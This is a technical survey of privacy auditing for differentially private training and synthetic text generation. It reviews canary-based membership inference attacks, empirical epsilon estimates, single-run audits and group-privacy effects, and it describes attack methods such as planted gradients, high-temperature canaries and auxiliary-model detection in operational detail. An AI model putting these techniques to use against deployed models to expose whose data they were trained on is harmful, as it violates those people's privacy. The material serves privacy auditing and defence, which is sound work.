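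In the run by Agrawal and colleagues, a target would enter about 205 of the 2,500 batches and so raise the total by about 205. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2.62 × √2,500, or 131. The shift is 1.56 times that standard deviation, which lets the attacker catch about 47% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. This ratio, μ, corresponds to an ε of roughly 7.4, compared with 7.7 from the formula above. The two differ slightly because a plain total weights every step equally, while the best possible test gives extra weight to unusually high readings.

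The attack comes so close to the proven bound because it matches the worst case in the proof. The planted gradient always has the full length C and never changes direction, and the attacker sees every noisy sum. Real records could still make the planted gradient harder to detect if their gradients were large at the chosen position. Agrawal and colleagues compared scores from real training with scores from 500 simulations without real records and found no detectable difference.

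The 2023 audit also cut the number of training runs from thousands to two. Each training step gives one observation, so one run with the planted gradient and one without it yield thousands. The auditor uses these to estimate the leakage of a single step, then computes the total for all steps with the same arithmetic as the privacy proof. Because the method assumes this arithmetic is valid, it could miss errors that appear only across steps, such as repeated noise. Even after Dorseuil and colleagues corrected for thresholds chosen after the runs, the audit showed leakage equal to most of the stated budget of ε = 8.

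### Weaker attackers

An outsider usually can't plant gradients, because the maker's own program computes them. The next strongest attacker plants a record and watches the updates, as a participant might in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model. The planted record's gradient tends to shrink as the model learns the record, and it changes direction as the parameters move. If the planted record in the example above moved the sum by only half of C in the direction the attacker watches, μ would fall from 1.56 to 0.78, and even a perfect audit could demonstrate an ε of only about 3.3.

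In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) tried to design inputs that would reproduce an attack with planted gradients. They could not control the length of the inputs' gradients from one pass through the data to the next, and the attack failed.

An attacker who sees only the final model also lacks the step-by-step readings, so the usual score is the model's loss (its error) on the planted record, which should be low if the model memorised it. Modi and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers with a planted image and 200 without it, at a proved ε of 10. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the empirical ε was 0.47 for an image with a wrong label, 1.14 for an image altered to fool the classifier, and 2.93 for ClipBKD. On MNIST (handwritten digits), the same three attacks gave 2.45, 3.03 and 3.46, and a blank image gave 3.71.

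Even these figures are generous, because Modi and colleagues picked the best threshold afterwards and converted through μ, as is common. When they used half of the models only to pick the threshold, the result for the blank image fell from 3.71 to 1.58, and direct conversion lowered it to 0.18. Direct conversion is very conservative with so few models, since it cannot give a result above 3.3 with 100 models on each side. However, they prove with small counterexamples that conversion through μ is not generally valid when the program samples batches at random or hides the intermediate models. These results suggest that 400 models are too few to say much about this attacker.

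The final model is not always hard to attack. According to Modi and colleagues, two other teams came within about 30% of the proved ε without seeing intermediate models, though both used the same shortcuts. One of them, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, planted ordinary records but started training from parameters chosen to maximize the leak. The proof allows any starting parameters, so this is a fair test of the guarantee but a poor guide to the risk in a normal run.

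The loss attack needs only the model's output probabilities, so anyone who can query the model for them can run it too. Some developers return only the predicted label. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack on HAMP, a defence that disguises the model's confidence but has no formal guarantee. The attacker queries the model on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image and records which copies it labels correctly. The attack identified 28.5% of the planted, mislabelled members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so hiding the probabilities gave little protection to records that the model had memorised.

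### Auditing in a single training run

Training hundreds of models for an audit is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that uses many canaries in a single run instead.

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each one. Heads puts the canary in the training data, next to ordinary records that are always there.
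2. The auditor trains the model once.
3. The auditor scores every canary. For a planted gradient, the score is the total reading at that canary's own position. For a planted record, it is the drop in the model's loss on it during training.
4. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates which values of ε are too small to explain so many.

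Earlier audits attacked many records per run but treated the results as independent without proof. Steinke and colleagues proved that, when δ = 0, the cap on correct guesses in the membership game, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), also holds for each canary's coin flip, even if the guesser knows the trained model and all earlier flips. The probability of getting at least any given number of r guesses right is therefore no higher than under a binomial distribution with r trials and that success rate. If an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 75 right, the raw estimate of ε is ln 3, or 1.10, and the 95% lower bound is about 0.70.

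Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 planted gradients (canaries) among the 50,000 training images. The canaries reduced accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8. The empirical ε was 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 at proved budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, so the true confidence level of these estimates is somewhat below 95%.

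The bounds were looser when the audit used planted images and only the final model. Adding more canaries did not always help, because a model with limited capacity cannot memorise many of them, though too few provide too little evidence. Adding ordinary training data weakened this attack considerably but did not affect the attack with planted gradients. Modi and colleagues later ran a one-run audit with 500 mislabelled images and measured an ε of only 0.20, against a proved ε of 10.

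Even with the best possible attack, the method's lower bound on ε can fall well short of the true value. Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated canaries. Each canary's score is +1 or −1, depending on a coin flip, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, which gives an exact ε of 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. An auditor who guessed on every canary would be right 69% of the time and could establish a lower bound of only about 0.8. Guessing on only the 1,510 most extreme scores gives 1,439 correct guesses, or 95%, and raises the bound to 2.675. Guessing on even fewer would improve accuracy but weaken the bound, because chance could more easily explain the result.

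Much of the remaining gap comes from δ. The bound must hold for any algorithm, including a contrived one that behaves well in most runs but occasionally reveals many canaries at once. Allowing for such an algorithm effectively multiplies δ by hundreds. In the simulation, 2.675 would be the exact ε at a δ of 0.0039, 393 times the δ the auditor set. The method is nearly tight for an algorithm that resembles biased coin flips, where 10,000 guesses demonstrate an ε of at least 3.87 when the true ε is 4.

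Later work has tried to recover some of this loss. Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri compare the guesses with the whole curve of permitted error rates instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), their auditor sorts the canaries into sets of K, trains on one random member of each set, and guesses which one it was. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin flip as a bit sent over a noisy channel and uses information theory to work out when a one-run audit can succeed. Audits of the final model are still the weakest, and *UniAud* (2025) warns that their loose results may understate the actual risk.

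### Using the scores instead of guesses

Agrawal and colleagues use each canary's score directly instead of converting it to "in", "out" or "abstain". The conversion loses information, because a canary just past the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it. Each score is a sum over thousands of noisy steps, so the scores form two bell curves, one for canaries in the data and one for those left out. The auditor estimates the centre and width of both curves, builds a 95% confidence region around the four estimates, and reports the lowest ε that any pair of curves in the region would give.

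At a proved ε of 8, this method gave an empirical ε of about 6.7 from one training run. The method of Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.7 on the same task, and that of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.3. The new bounds ranged from 63% to 84% of the proved ε across the budgets tested. With 100 canaries, they were tighter than the bounds from the older methods with nearly 2,500.

The gain matters in practice when the code is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately introduced three errors into a program with a claimed ε of 8.

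| Training program, claimed ε = 8 | True ε | Yes-or-no guesses | Guesses compared with the whole error curve | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the budget allows for | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the calculation | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

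Yes-or-no guesses missed all three errors, even one that nearly tripled ε. The intermediate method caught two, and the Gaussian scores caught all three.

The method depends on the scores following bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that for their settings the approximation error is about 0.00000002, far below the δ of 0.00001. Their confidence region comes from resampling the scores, which is reliable only with enough canaries, and a more cautious region gave lower bounds. A flaw that leaks data in rare runs would probably not show up in the two curves. The method also needs planted gradients and access to every training step, so a model's maker can use it to check their own code, but an outsider with only the finished model cannot.

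### Whether the proved epsilon overstates the real one

Audits yielded about 6.7 with planted gradients but often less than 3 with planted records, which raises the question of whether DP-SGD is safer in normal use than its budget suggests. Model developers have good reason to hope so, because higher accuracy has required a larger ε. Modi and colleagues point out that standard private training on CIFAR-10 had reached at most 60% accuracy at an ε of about 1 and needed an ε of about 8 to exceed 80%.

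They approached the question indirectly, by asking whether a change to the training could lower the audited ε while the proved ε stayed the same. After each pass through the data, their filter permanently drops the five records in every class whose gradients have the largest single entry. By the end of training, it has dropped up to 10% of the data.

The filter does not affect the proof because each record's score depends only on that record and the current private model. When two datasets differ by one record, they still differ by one record after the filter removes the five highest scorers from each. If the extra record is among the five, its dataset keeps one ordinary record that the other loses. If it isn't, both datasets lose the same five records. The next step can therefore proceed as before.

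The table shows the empirical ε at a proved ε of 10 for an attacker who sees only the final model.

| Planted image | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the classifier | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

In a broader test with 25 combinations of dataset, model and budget, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of them.

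Modi and colleagues conclude that either the filtered training really has a smaller ε than the proof gives, or auditors need better tests, but their experiments do not settle which. The filter looks for odd records, and a planted image is odd, so the audit may mostly show that the program deleted the planted image. They designed an image to escape the filter, but the program still dropped it well before the end of training, and the audited ε fell from 1.96 to 0. Attackers who could plant gradients did better. One group of 500 identical gradients, just small enough to avoid the filter, gave an audited ε of 27.26 with or without it. That is about the highest value an audit can compute through μ from 200 models per side. It measures the joint leakage of 500 records, so it does not contradict a budget of 10 for one record, but it shows that the filter gives no protection against this attacker.

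One side experiment is more relevant to ordinary people's records. It used MNIST digits, with a quarter of each class in an unusual colour, and trained without the filter. The audited ε was 1.15 for a target in the minority and 0.04 for one in the majority. Leakage can evidently differ greatly between people under the same proved budget. The filter mostly removes minority records, and it removed all of them when they made up only 0.5% of a class.

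Audits do not justify quoting a smaller ε than the proved one for DP-SGD in normal use. The proved ε is nearly exact for an attacker who can plant gradients and observe training. The true ε may well be lower for an outsider who has only the final model, but a low audit result cannot establish that.

### Language models

Text audits face the same difficulty, and the choice of canary matters even more. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Ashwinee Panda and co-authors argue that models did not memorize the canaries in earlier audits well enough. One of their own canaries ends in a token (a word or piece of a word) that appears nowhere else in the training data, so other documents hardly affect the parameters tied to that token. On a small Qwen model fine-tuned without differential privacy, their canaries let an attacker identify 49.6% of members at a false-positive rate of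 1%, compared with 4.2% for the earlier canaries.

For a model trained with a proved ε of 4, one audit demonstrated an ε of about 1. The audit used no reference models, planted gradients or intermediate versions of the model, so it is a realistic test for a company that audits a fine-tuned model once. But the demonstrated ε was only a quarter of the budget, so the audit would miss an error that tripled the true ε.

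Most developers start from a model that someone else trained on public text and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on private documents. The privacy budget then covers only the fine-tuning data. If a private document was also in the public text, DP-SGD does not limit what the model learned from it during the earlier training.

The public text used to train a model can affect how much private data the model leaks after fine-tuning, even when the two sets do not overlap. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Bartłomiej Marek and co-authors (2026) attacked privately fine-tuned models while varying how closely the private data resembled the public text. At the same proved budget, the attacks worked better when the resemblance was closer. For private data unlike the public text, the strongest protection came from methods such as LoRA, which train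 a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged. The leakage measured in an audit of a model fine-tuned on one kind of document therefore may not hold for another kind, even if ε, δ and the code stay the same.

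## Planted test sequences in synthetic text

Someone who receives only synthetic text cannot query the language model that produced it. To measure what this person could learn, an auditor plants test sequences, called canaries, in the private documents, fine-tunes the model on those documents, samples text with the prompts the maker intends to use, and searches that text for traces of the canaries. A canary may leave no trace because the model did not memorise it, or because the model memorised it but never generated anything resembling it.

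### Searching for copies

The most obvious trace a training record can leave in synthetic text is a verbatim copy. For *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 1.9 million Yelp reviews. They added 1, 10 or 100 copies of each of five invented reviews containing private details, such as a particular address in Boise in a complaint about a slow delivery. Without differential privacy, four of the five details appeared in the synthetic reviews at 100 copies, and none appeared at 10 copies or fewer. At ε = 4, none appeared at any number of copies.

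Searching the synthetic text for copies misses details the model learned but did not write. Yue and colleagues also ranked each planted detail among 10,000 similar ones, such as other addresses, by the probability the model gave it. Without differential privacy, all the details planted 10 times ranked first, although none had appeared in the synthetic text. At ε = 4, the average rank was 3,926 for details planted once, 3,320 for those planted 10 times and 969 for those planted 100 times.

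The paper concludes that private training effectively eliminates the risk, but the average rank of 969 does not fit that conclusion well. If the five details were no more likely than the alternatives, their average rank would be that low in only about one in 4,500 experiments. The base model may have favoured some of them from the start, but the rank also improved as the number of copies grew. The private model had probably learned something about the details, even though they never appeared in the text it generated.

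### Why strange sequences rarely surface

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, looked for subtler traces. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News) and short statements paired with hypotheses (SNLI). They generated as many synthetic texts as real ones, using the same short prompts as in training, such as "This is a news article about Sport". For each dataset they prepared 1,000 canaries and planted about half of them, 12 times each.

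Their most successful attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It estimates the probability that one word follows another as

(number of times the pair occurs + 1) / (number of times the first word occurs + V)

where V is the number of different words in the text. Suppose V is 20,000 and "Getty" occurs 50 times, 45 of them before "Images". The estimate is 46/20,050, or about 0.0023. If neither word occurred, it would be 1/20,000, which is 46 times smaller. The attack multiplies these probabilities along the whole canary. Two other attacks average the similarity between the canary and the 25 synthetic texts closest to it, measured by shared words or by a neural network's representation of the meaning.

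A canary made of common phrases gets a high score whether or not it was in the training data. To correct for this, Meeus and colleagues trained four reference models, each with half of the canaries, generated synthetic text from all four, and divided the canary's score by its average score on those texts. The reference models used the real private dataset, so an auditor could run this attack but few outsiders could.

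The experiment compared ordinary canaries, which were real records held back from the dataset, with strange ones written by a language model. The strange canaries had a perplexity of about 250, meaning that each next word was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 250 equally likely options. The table gives the AUC of the word-pair attack on the text and of an attack on the model's probabilities.

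| Dataset | Ordinary canaries, attack on the model | Ordinary canaries, attack on the text | Strange canaries, attack on the model | Strange canaries, attack on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.999 | 0.620 |
| AG News | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.996 | 0.654 |
| SNLI | 0.892 | 0.718 | 0.998 | 0.534 |

When Meeus and colleagues raised the perplexity of their canaries towards that of random words, the canaries became easier to detect in the model, but detection in the synthetic text fell to chance. This is probably because the program draws each word from the smallest set of candidates that together have a 95% probability. After a prompt for a film review, that set contains ordinary opening words and almost never the odd opening of a high-perplexity canary, so the model rarely gets to the continuation it has memorised.

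Even a detectable canary rarely leaves a recognisable passage in the synthetic text. In one experiment on film reviews, each canary had 50 words, or 49 word pairs. On average, 29.6 of these pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 when it was not. Eight-word sequences almost never matched in either case. The two similarity attacks therefore did worse than the attack based on word pairs, with AUCs of 0.60 and 0.59 on ordinary SST-2 canaries.

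The canary that the attack identified most confidently contained the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice, and the synthetic text reproduced that part. Two of the reference models had trained on the same canary, but their text did not contain the phrase. A memorised sequence can therefore appear in the output of one training run and not another, so a clean result for one release does not guarantee a clean result for another model trained in the same way.

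The word-pair attack also grew stronger when the attacker had more synthetic text from the same model, up to eight times as much. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that an audit of synthetic text covers only the batch examined, whereas a model that passes a direct audit can keep generating text without another audit. But an auditor can't rely on the model's results to find the people whom the text exposes, because Meeus and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.2 between a canary's scores in the attacks on the model and on the text.

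### Canaries with an ordinary opening

Meeus and colleagues combined the two kinds to get a canary that the model both memorises and reproduces. Their hybrid canary opens with the first words of a real record, which give the generator a plausible way to start, and continues with an improbable ending, which gives the model something distinctive to memorise. The base model generates this ending at a raised sampling temperature. The researchers kept the perplexity of the whole canary at about 31, varied the length of the opening, and planted each canary 16 times.

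On film reviews, the AUC rose from 0.673 for canaries with no ordinary opening to 0.760 for hybrids with an ordinary opening of 30 words. Wholly ordinary canaries reached 0.741. On news articles, the best hybrids had an opening of 20 words and an AUC of 0.716, compared with 0.692 for no ordinary opening and 0.676 for wholly ordinary canaries. With about 500 canaries on each side, an AUC in this range has a standard error of about 0.016, so only the gain from 0.673 to 0.760 is clearly more than chance. The hybrids also did not help at low false-positive rates, which matter most for an individual. At a rate of 1%, the attack detected 6.9% of the best hybrids on film reviews and 10.1% of the wholly ordinary canaries.

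An ordinary opening therefore helps on some data, but the case for the full combination is weak. The openings also come from private records, so the auditor has to keep these canaries as confidential as the data.

### Canaries sampled at high temperature

To avoid using private records, Mitchell and colleagues generated the canaries with Gemma 3, Google's open language model. They prompted it to write internal emails from a large American energy company around the year 2000, in the style of the Enron emails they wanted to protect. They sampled at temperatures from 0.8 to 3. Raising the temperature makes the model's probabilities for the next word more even. If two candidate words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have about 68% and 32% at a temperature of 3.

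A canary generated at a temperature of 0.8 reads like a real email about a late propane delivery to Midland, Texas. At a temperature of 3, the text breaks down after a few words into fragments from many alphabets. Because these canaries contain no private information, the auditor can read them and plant them many times without exposing anyone.

For the main experiment, they wrote 6,000 canaries of each type, planted 3,000 at random and kept 3,000 back. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, without differential privacy, on about 466,000 Enron emails. To detect traces in the text, they used a second language model instead of word counts:

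1. They sampled 100,000 synthetic emails from the fine-tuned model.
2. They took a fresh copy of the public Gemma 3 and fine-tuned it on the synthetic emails alone, in five passes. This copy is the auxiliary model.
3. They scored all 6,000 canaries by how much more probable each one was under the auxiliary model than under the public one.
4. They estimated μ from how far the scores of planted and unplanted canaries lay apart.

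A canary may shift the synthetic text in thousands of tiny ways, none of which stands out in a comparison with any single email. Training on all 100,000 emails lets the auxiliary model accumulate these shifts. The method needs no reference models trained on private data, so an outsider who suspects that a particular document was in the training set could run it, but it takes about as much computing as the original fine-tuning.

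The table shows the results for the text. The word-pair column uses Meeus and colleagues' scores without the correction from reference models.

| Canary | μ, auxiliary model, 10 copies | Caught at 1% false positives, 10 copies | μ, auxiliary model, 3 copies | μ, word pairs, 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 2.21 | 20.8% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
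| Temperature 2.0 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 3.0 | 2.52 | 24.3% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Hybrid | 2.04 | 17.2% | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Held-back Enron emails | 1.45 | 12.3% | – | 0.23 |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | – | 0.20 |

Testing the model itself gave μ = 7.17 for the hottest canaries at ten copies, the highest value the test can return. Releasing only text therefore reduced the measured leakage for the same canaries from at least 7.17 to 2.52, but the attacker could still pick out about a quarter of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The auxiliary model also completed some planted canaries from their first 50 tokens, and did so best for the cool, natural-sounding ones.

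The small values of μ should be read with caution because Mitchell and colleagues report μ at the best threshold and, in the comparison with word pairs, at the best point in the auxiliary model's training. With 3,000 canaries on each side, choosing the best threshold would typically give a μ between 0.1 and 0.3 even if the scores carried no information. The word-pair results are therefore close to chance, as is the 0.26 for the hottest canaries at three copies. The order of the canaries also reverses between the two experiments, with the coolest emails leaving the strongest trace at three copies. This suggests that an audit should include several temperatures.

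The comparison is somewhat unfair to word pairs, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. With four reference models and 12 copies, the word-pair attack on ordinary film reviews had an AUC of 0.741, corresponding to a μ of about 0.9. This shows that much of the word-pair attack's weakness comes from the missing correction, but not how the two methods would rank under equal conditions, because the datasets differ.

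### An error in the pseudocode

The pseudocode for the whole procedure passes the planted canaries to the step that trains the auxiliary model. If this were implemented literally, the auxiliary model would memorise the canaries directly, and the audit would show heavy leakage even if the synthetic emails contained no trace of them.

This is almost certainly a notation error. The main text and the appendix both describe training on the 100,000 synthetic emails only, and the results also support that reading. Five passes over a dataset with three copies of each canary would have shown the auxiliary model every planted canary 15 times. The main model separated the hottest canaries perfectly after only ten exposures, yet the auxiliary model's μ for those canaries at three copies was 0.26. Anyone who reimplements the audit should leave the canaries out of this step.

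### Results under private training

Both teams also tried DP-SGD, but only one of them attacked text from a privately trained model.

Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B at ε = 8 and ran the word-pair attack on the synthetic text. The AUC was 0.48 on SST-2, 0.52 on AG News and 0.49 on SNLI, all within about one standard error of chance. The synthetic text remained useful: a classifier trained on it labelled 91.6% of film reviews correctly, against 92.3% for one trained on real reviews. Based on these results, the researchers call differential privacy a strong defence.

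This was a weak test, however, because it used the strange canaries with no ordinary opening, which were hard to detect even without differential privacy. On SNLI, the AUC without privacy was only 0.534, so there was almost no leakage for the noise to remove. The results for SST-2 and AG News are more informative because the attack had worked there, with AUCs of 0.620 and 0.654. An attack using ordinary canaries or an auxiliary model might still have detected leakage at ε = 8.

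Mitchell and colleagues ran their private experiments on the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, with a single copy of each canary, and attacked only the model. Their noise multiplier was 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, which is hundreds of times smaller than the common recommendation for a real guarantee. After about 2,700 steps, the private model matched the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, and the proved μ was about 13,000. That figure assumes a canary takes part in every step. If it takes part five times, as it would on average, μ is about 570. A second experiment stopped after about 1,350 steps, with a μ of about 9,300, or 440 if a canary takes part three times.

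Budgets this large guarantee almost no privacy, since even μ = 7 allows an attacker to tell members from non-members almost perfectly. The audit also could not have shown that the budgets were exceeded, because its estimate cannot go above 7.17. The experiments do show that the choice of canary changes the audit's result. After the longer run, only canaries from the high-temperature method had a μ above 1.35, the level at which an attacker catches 75% of members while wrongly flagging 25% of non-members. An auditor using only the older canaries would have missed the leak. In the shorter run, adding even this tiny amount of noise to training lowered μ below 1.35 for most types of canary.

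### What repetition does to the budget

Most of these results come from canaries that the auditor planted 10, 12 or 16 times, because a single copy usually left too faint a trace. The stated ε covers the addition or removal of one record, so a sequence with k copies has a weaker guarantee. The add/remove inequality applies once for each copy, so k copies can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^(kε), and the δ terms build up along the way. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, state the resulting rule, known as group privacy:

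Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

where D and D′ differ in k records. Gaussian noise follows a simpler rule, since k copies shift the total k times as far and multiply μ by k. The table applies both rules to a generator with ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001, which corresponds to μ = 0.27.

| Copies | ε from group privacy | δ from group privacy | μ, Gaussian noise | Highest TPR at 5% FPR, Gaussian noise |
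|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.27 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0001 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 85% |
| 16 | 16 | above 1, so no guarantee | 4.3 | 99.6% |

A generator that stays within a strict privacy budget may still let an attacker recognise 85% of the sequences that occur ten times. An auditor who compared that rate with the 8.5% cap for a single record would wrongly report a violation.

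The same mistake can occur with an empirical epsilon. Suppose the maker states ε = 1 with δ = 0, and an auditor trains 1,000 models with ten copies of a canary and 1,000 without it. The attack flags 600 of the first group and 50 of the second. The lower confidence bound on the true-positive rate is 56.9% and the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 6.54%, so the empirical epsilon is ln(0.569/0.0654) = 2.16. This is more than twice the stated budget, but it is for ten records combined. Jagielski and colleagues divide such a result by k, the number of copies. Here that gives 0.22 per record, which is no sign of a violation.

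Repeating a planted sequence makes its trace easier to find, but dividing epsilon by the number of copies lowers the highest value that the audit can report. With 1,000 runs per side, even a perfect attack certifies an epsilon of at most 5.6, or 0.56 per record with ten copies. No attack in this design could therefore refute a claim of ε = 1.

Dividing by k is safe but can understate the leakage. *Auditing Private Prediction* (2024) notes that a test with several changed records can match the true budget only if the conversion between one record and the group loses nothing. A better method is to calculate the guarantee for k records directly and compare it with the undivided result. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) calculates such guarantees for training runs of 2,000 steps in which each record has a 1% chance of entering a batch. At a fixed δ, the group's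 ε stays close to k times the single-record ε, even when the group's ε reaches about 50. The general formula gives values that grow exponentially, and with a noise multiplier of 1 the standard software returns infinity for nine records.

For the Enron emails, the distinction changes the meaning of the main result. A μ of 2.52 corresponds to an ε of about 13 at δ = 0.00001. But it came from ten copies, so under the Gaussian rule it demonstrates a μ of only 0.25 per email, or an ε of about 0.9. The model had no privacy protection, yet this audit of its text could not have refuted a claim of ε = 1 for single emails. Even the flawless attack on the model gives a μ of only 0.72 per email, or an ε of about 3.

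If an attack cannot detect 12 copies of a sequence at ε = 8, as in the experiment of Meeus and colleagues, it would do no better with one copy. Repetition therefore makes a negative result more reassuring, within the limits of the attack. Planting many different canaries does not weaken the guarantee the way copies do, provided the auditor decides at random and independently whether to include each one. Steinke and colleagues rely on this independence to avoid group privacy.

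Repetition also complicates a comparison of two private code generators. *PrivCode++* (2026) reports that an earlier system, PrivCode, leaked up to 40% of some canaries at ε = 4 when each was repeated up to 100 times. For 100 copies, group privacy allows an ε of 400, so the leakage rate alone does not show whether PrivCode met its guarantee. The paper's explanation is more worrying, because the leaks occurred when the canary was in the prompt describing a programming task, and PrivCode uses those sensitive prompts both in training and in generation. Reading private prompts again during sampling is not post-processing, so the training budget does not cover what they reveal. The newer system leaked no canaries in any test.

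### One person with many records

A diagnosis that a person mentions in ten emails has the same protection as a canary with ten copies. If the budget covers single emails at ε = 1, the table above gives that protection, and with Gaussian noise an attacker could detect up to 85% of such people at a false-positive rate of 5%. Private fine-tuning software usually protects single records by default, so many people in a collection of emails or chats would get this level of protection.

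The maker can instead state a budget for each person and limit everyone to at most b records. In a simple version described by Ponomareva and colleagues, the maker discards the extra records and trains with a single-record budget of ε/b and δ/b. That δ is too large unless ε is small. For a personal budget of ε = 4 with b = 4, the single-record ε is 1, and group privacy multiplies δ by 31. The maker has to divide δ by 31 instead of 4, or use accounting designed for groups. Ponomareva and colleagues also suggest starting with the median number of records per person as b, because a limit of one record discards much of the data.

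Repeated canaries are the right test for a personal privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues advise planting each canary at least b times, to imitate someone whose records all contain the same secret. The auditor can then compare the result directly with the personal ε, without a group privacy adjustment. To test secrets that a small group shares, they suggest more copies, such as 4b, which requires that adjustment.

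Emails raise a further difficulty because each one may belong to several people. If the maker counts an email only towards its sender's limit, the recipient's secrets may appear in many messages that don't count towards the recipient's own limit. Counting each email towards the limit of everyone involved fixes this, but the maker must then discard more emails. No limit on each person's records can fully protect a fact that several people write about independently, such as an illness in their family.

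Yue and colleagues tested such groups at increasing sizes by planting differently worded reviews that all praised Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, then training at ε = 4. With 100 planted reviews, the subject never appeared in the synthetic text. With 1,000, it appeared ten times, and with 10,000 it made up 1.7% of the synthetic reviews, three times its share of the real ones. That result would be appropriate if 10,000 diners had written the reviews, since the generator would have learned a public fact about a restaurant, but if one person had written them all, the same budget would have given that person practically no protection.

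### The cost of planting

Canaries also affect the synthetic data meant for release. Ten copies each of 3,000 canaries replaced 6.4% of the Enron training emails, and Mitchell and colleagues found that high-temperature canaries made the synthetic emails less like real ones. In the film-review experiment, strange canaries under ordinary labels lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic text from 91.5% to 89.3%.

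A developer can train a second model without canaries and release text from that one. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this reasonable if canaries are harming quality, but they prefer a single model where possible, because the audit then covers the model that produces the released text. Another option is to plant no canaries and compare the real records used in training with similar records held out of training.

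## Tests on a single release with held-out records

An auditor can compare used records with held-out ones using only one synthetic dataset. The auditor plants no canaries, trains no reference models and needs no access to the generator, so the method works on text from a commercial language model that the auditor can only query. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the auditing of released data as an important but very young field. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) built such an audit in *Phantoms and Disclosures* and applied it to text from rewriting, ordinary fine-tuning and DP-SGD.

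The auditor treats everything one person contributed as a single record and assigns each record to one of two groups by an independent coin flip. The generator receives only the first group. The auditor then looks for traces of both groups in the synthetic data. The held-out group serves as a control, as in a drug trial, showing what would have happened if a person's data had not been used.

### Rare features and phantom disclosures

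The auditor looks only for features that are rare in the combined data, because a common phrase is no evidence about any one person. Amin and colleagues use three kinds:

- personal identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, that belong to only one person. A Google tool for detecting sensitive data finds them.
- sequences of 11 to 20 words that occur in only one person's text.
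- unusual meaning. An embedding model turns each text into 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The auditor keeps the 5% of texts that lie farthest, on average, from their ten nearest neighbours.

Some rare features in the synthetic data match held-out people, whose records were withheld from the generator, so a match alone does not prove a leak. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures and give three causes. The generator may have learned a general pattern, such as a common area code, which makes it more likely to produce a real phone number by accident. It may also have tended to produce such data from the start, since a language model can write realistic phone numbers before anyone fine-tunes it. Finally, the held-out data may be public and may have been part of the language model's original training data.

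*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) independently supports the second cause. On a small pathology dataset, the original model produced more personal identifiers than the fine-tuned one. The paper suggests that the original model was inventing plausible names and serial numbers.

A phantom can still harm someone, because the phone number in the synthetic email may belong to a real person. But a phantom does not show that the release revealed anything about its source data, so counting every rare match as memorised overstates the leakage.

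### The feature-match test

If the generator learned nothing from individual records, the probability that a match falls on a used record equals the probability that the coin flip selects a record for use. With a fair coin, about half of the matches should fall on used records. Amin and colleagues call this the zero-learning hypothesis. Their test statistic T is the number of matches that fall on used records.

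Matches are not independent pieces of evidence, because one record may account for many of them. Let dᵢ be the number of matches that belong to record i. At 95% confidence, the certified share of matches from used records is

share = T/Σdᵢ − 1.22 · √(Σdᵢ²)/Σdᵢ

The subtracted term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its average. If the certified share exceeds the probability p that a record was used, the auditor rejects the hypothesis of zero learning.

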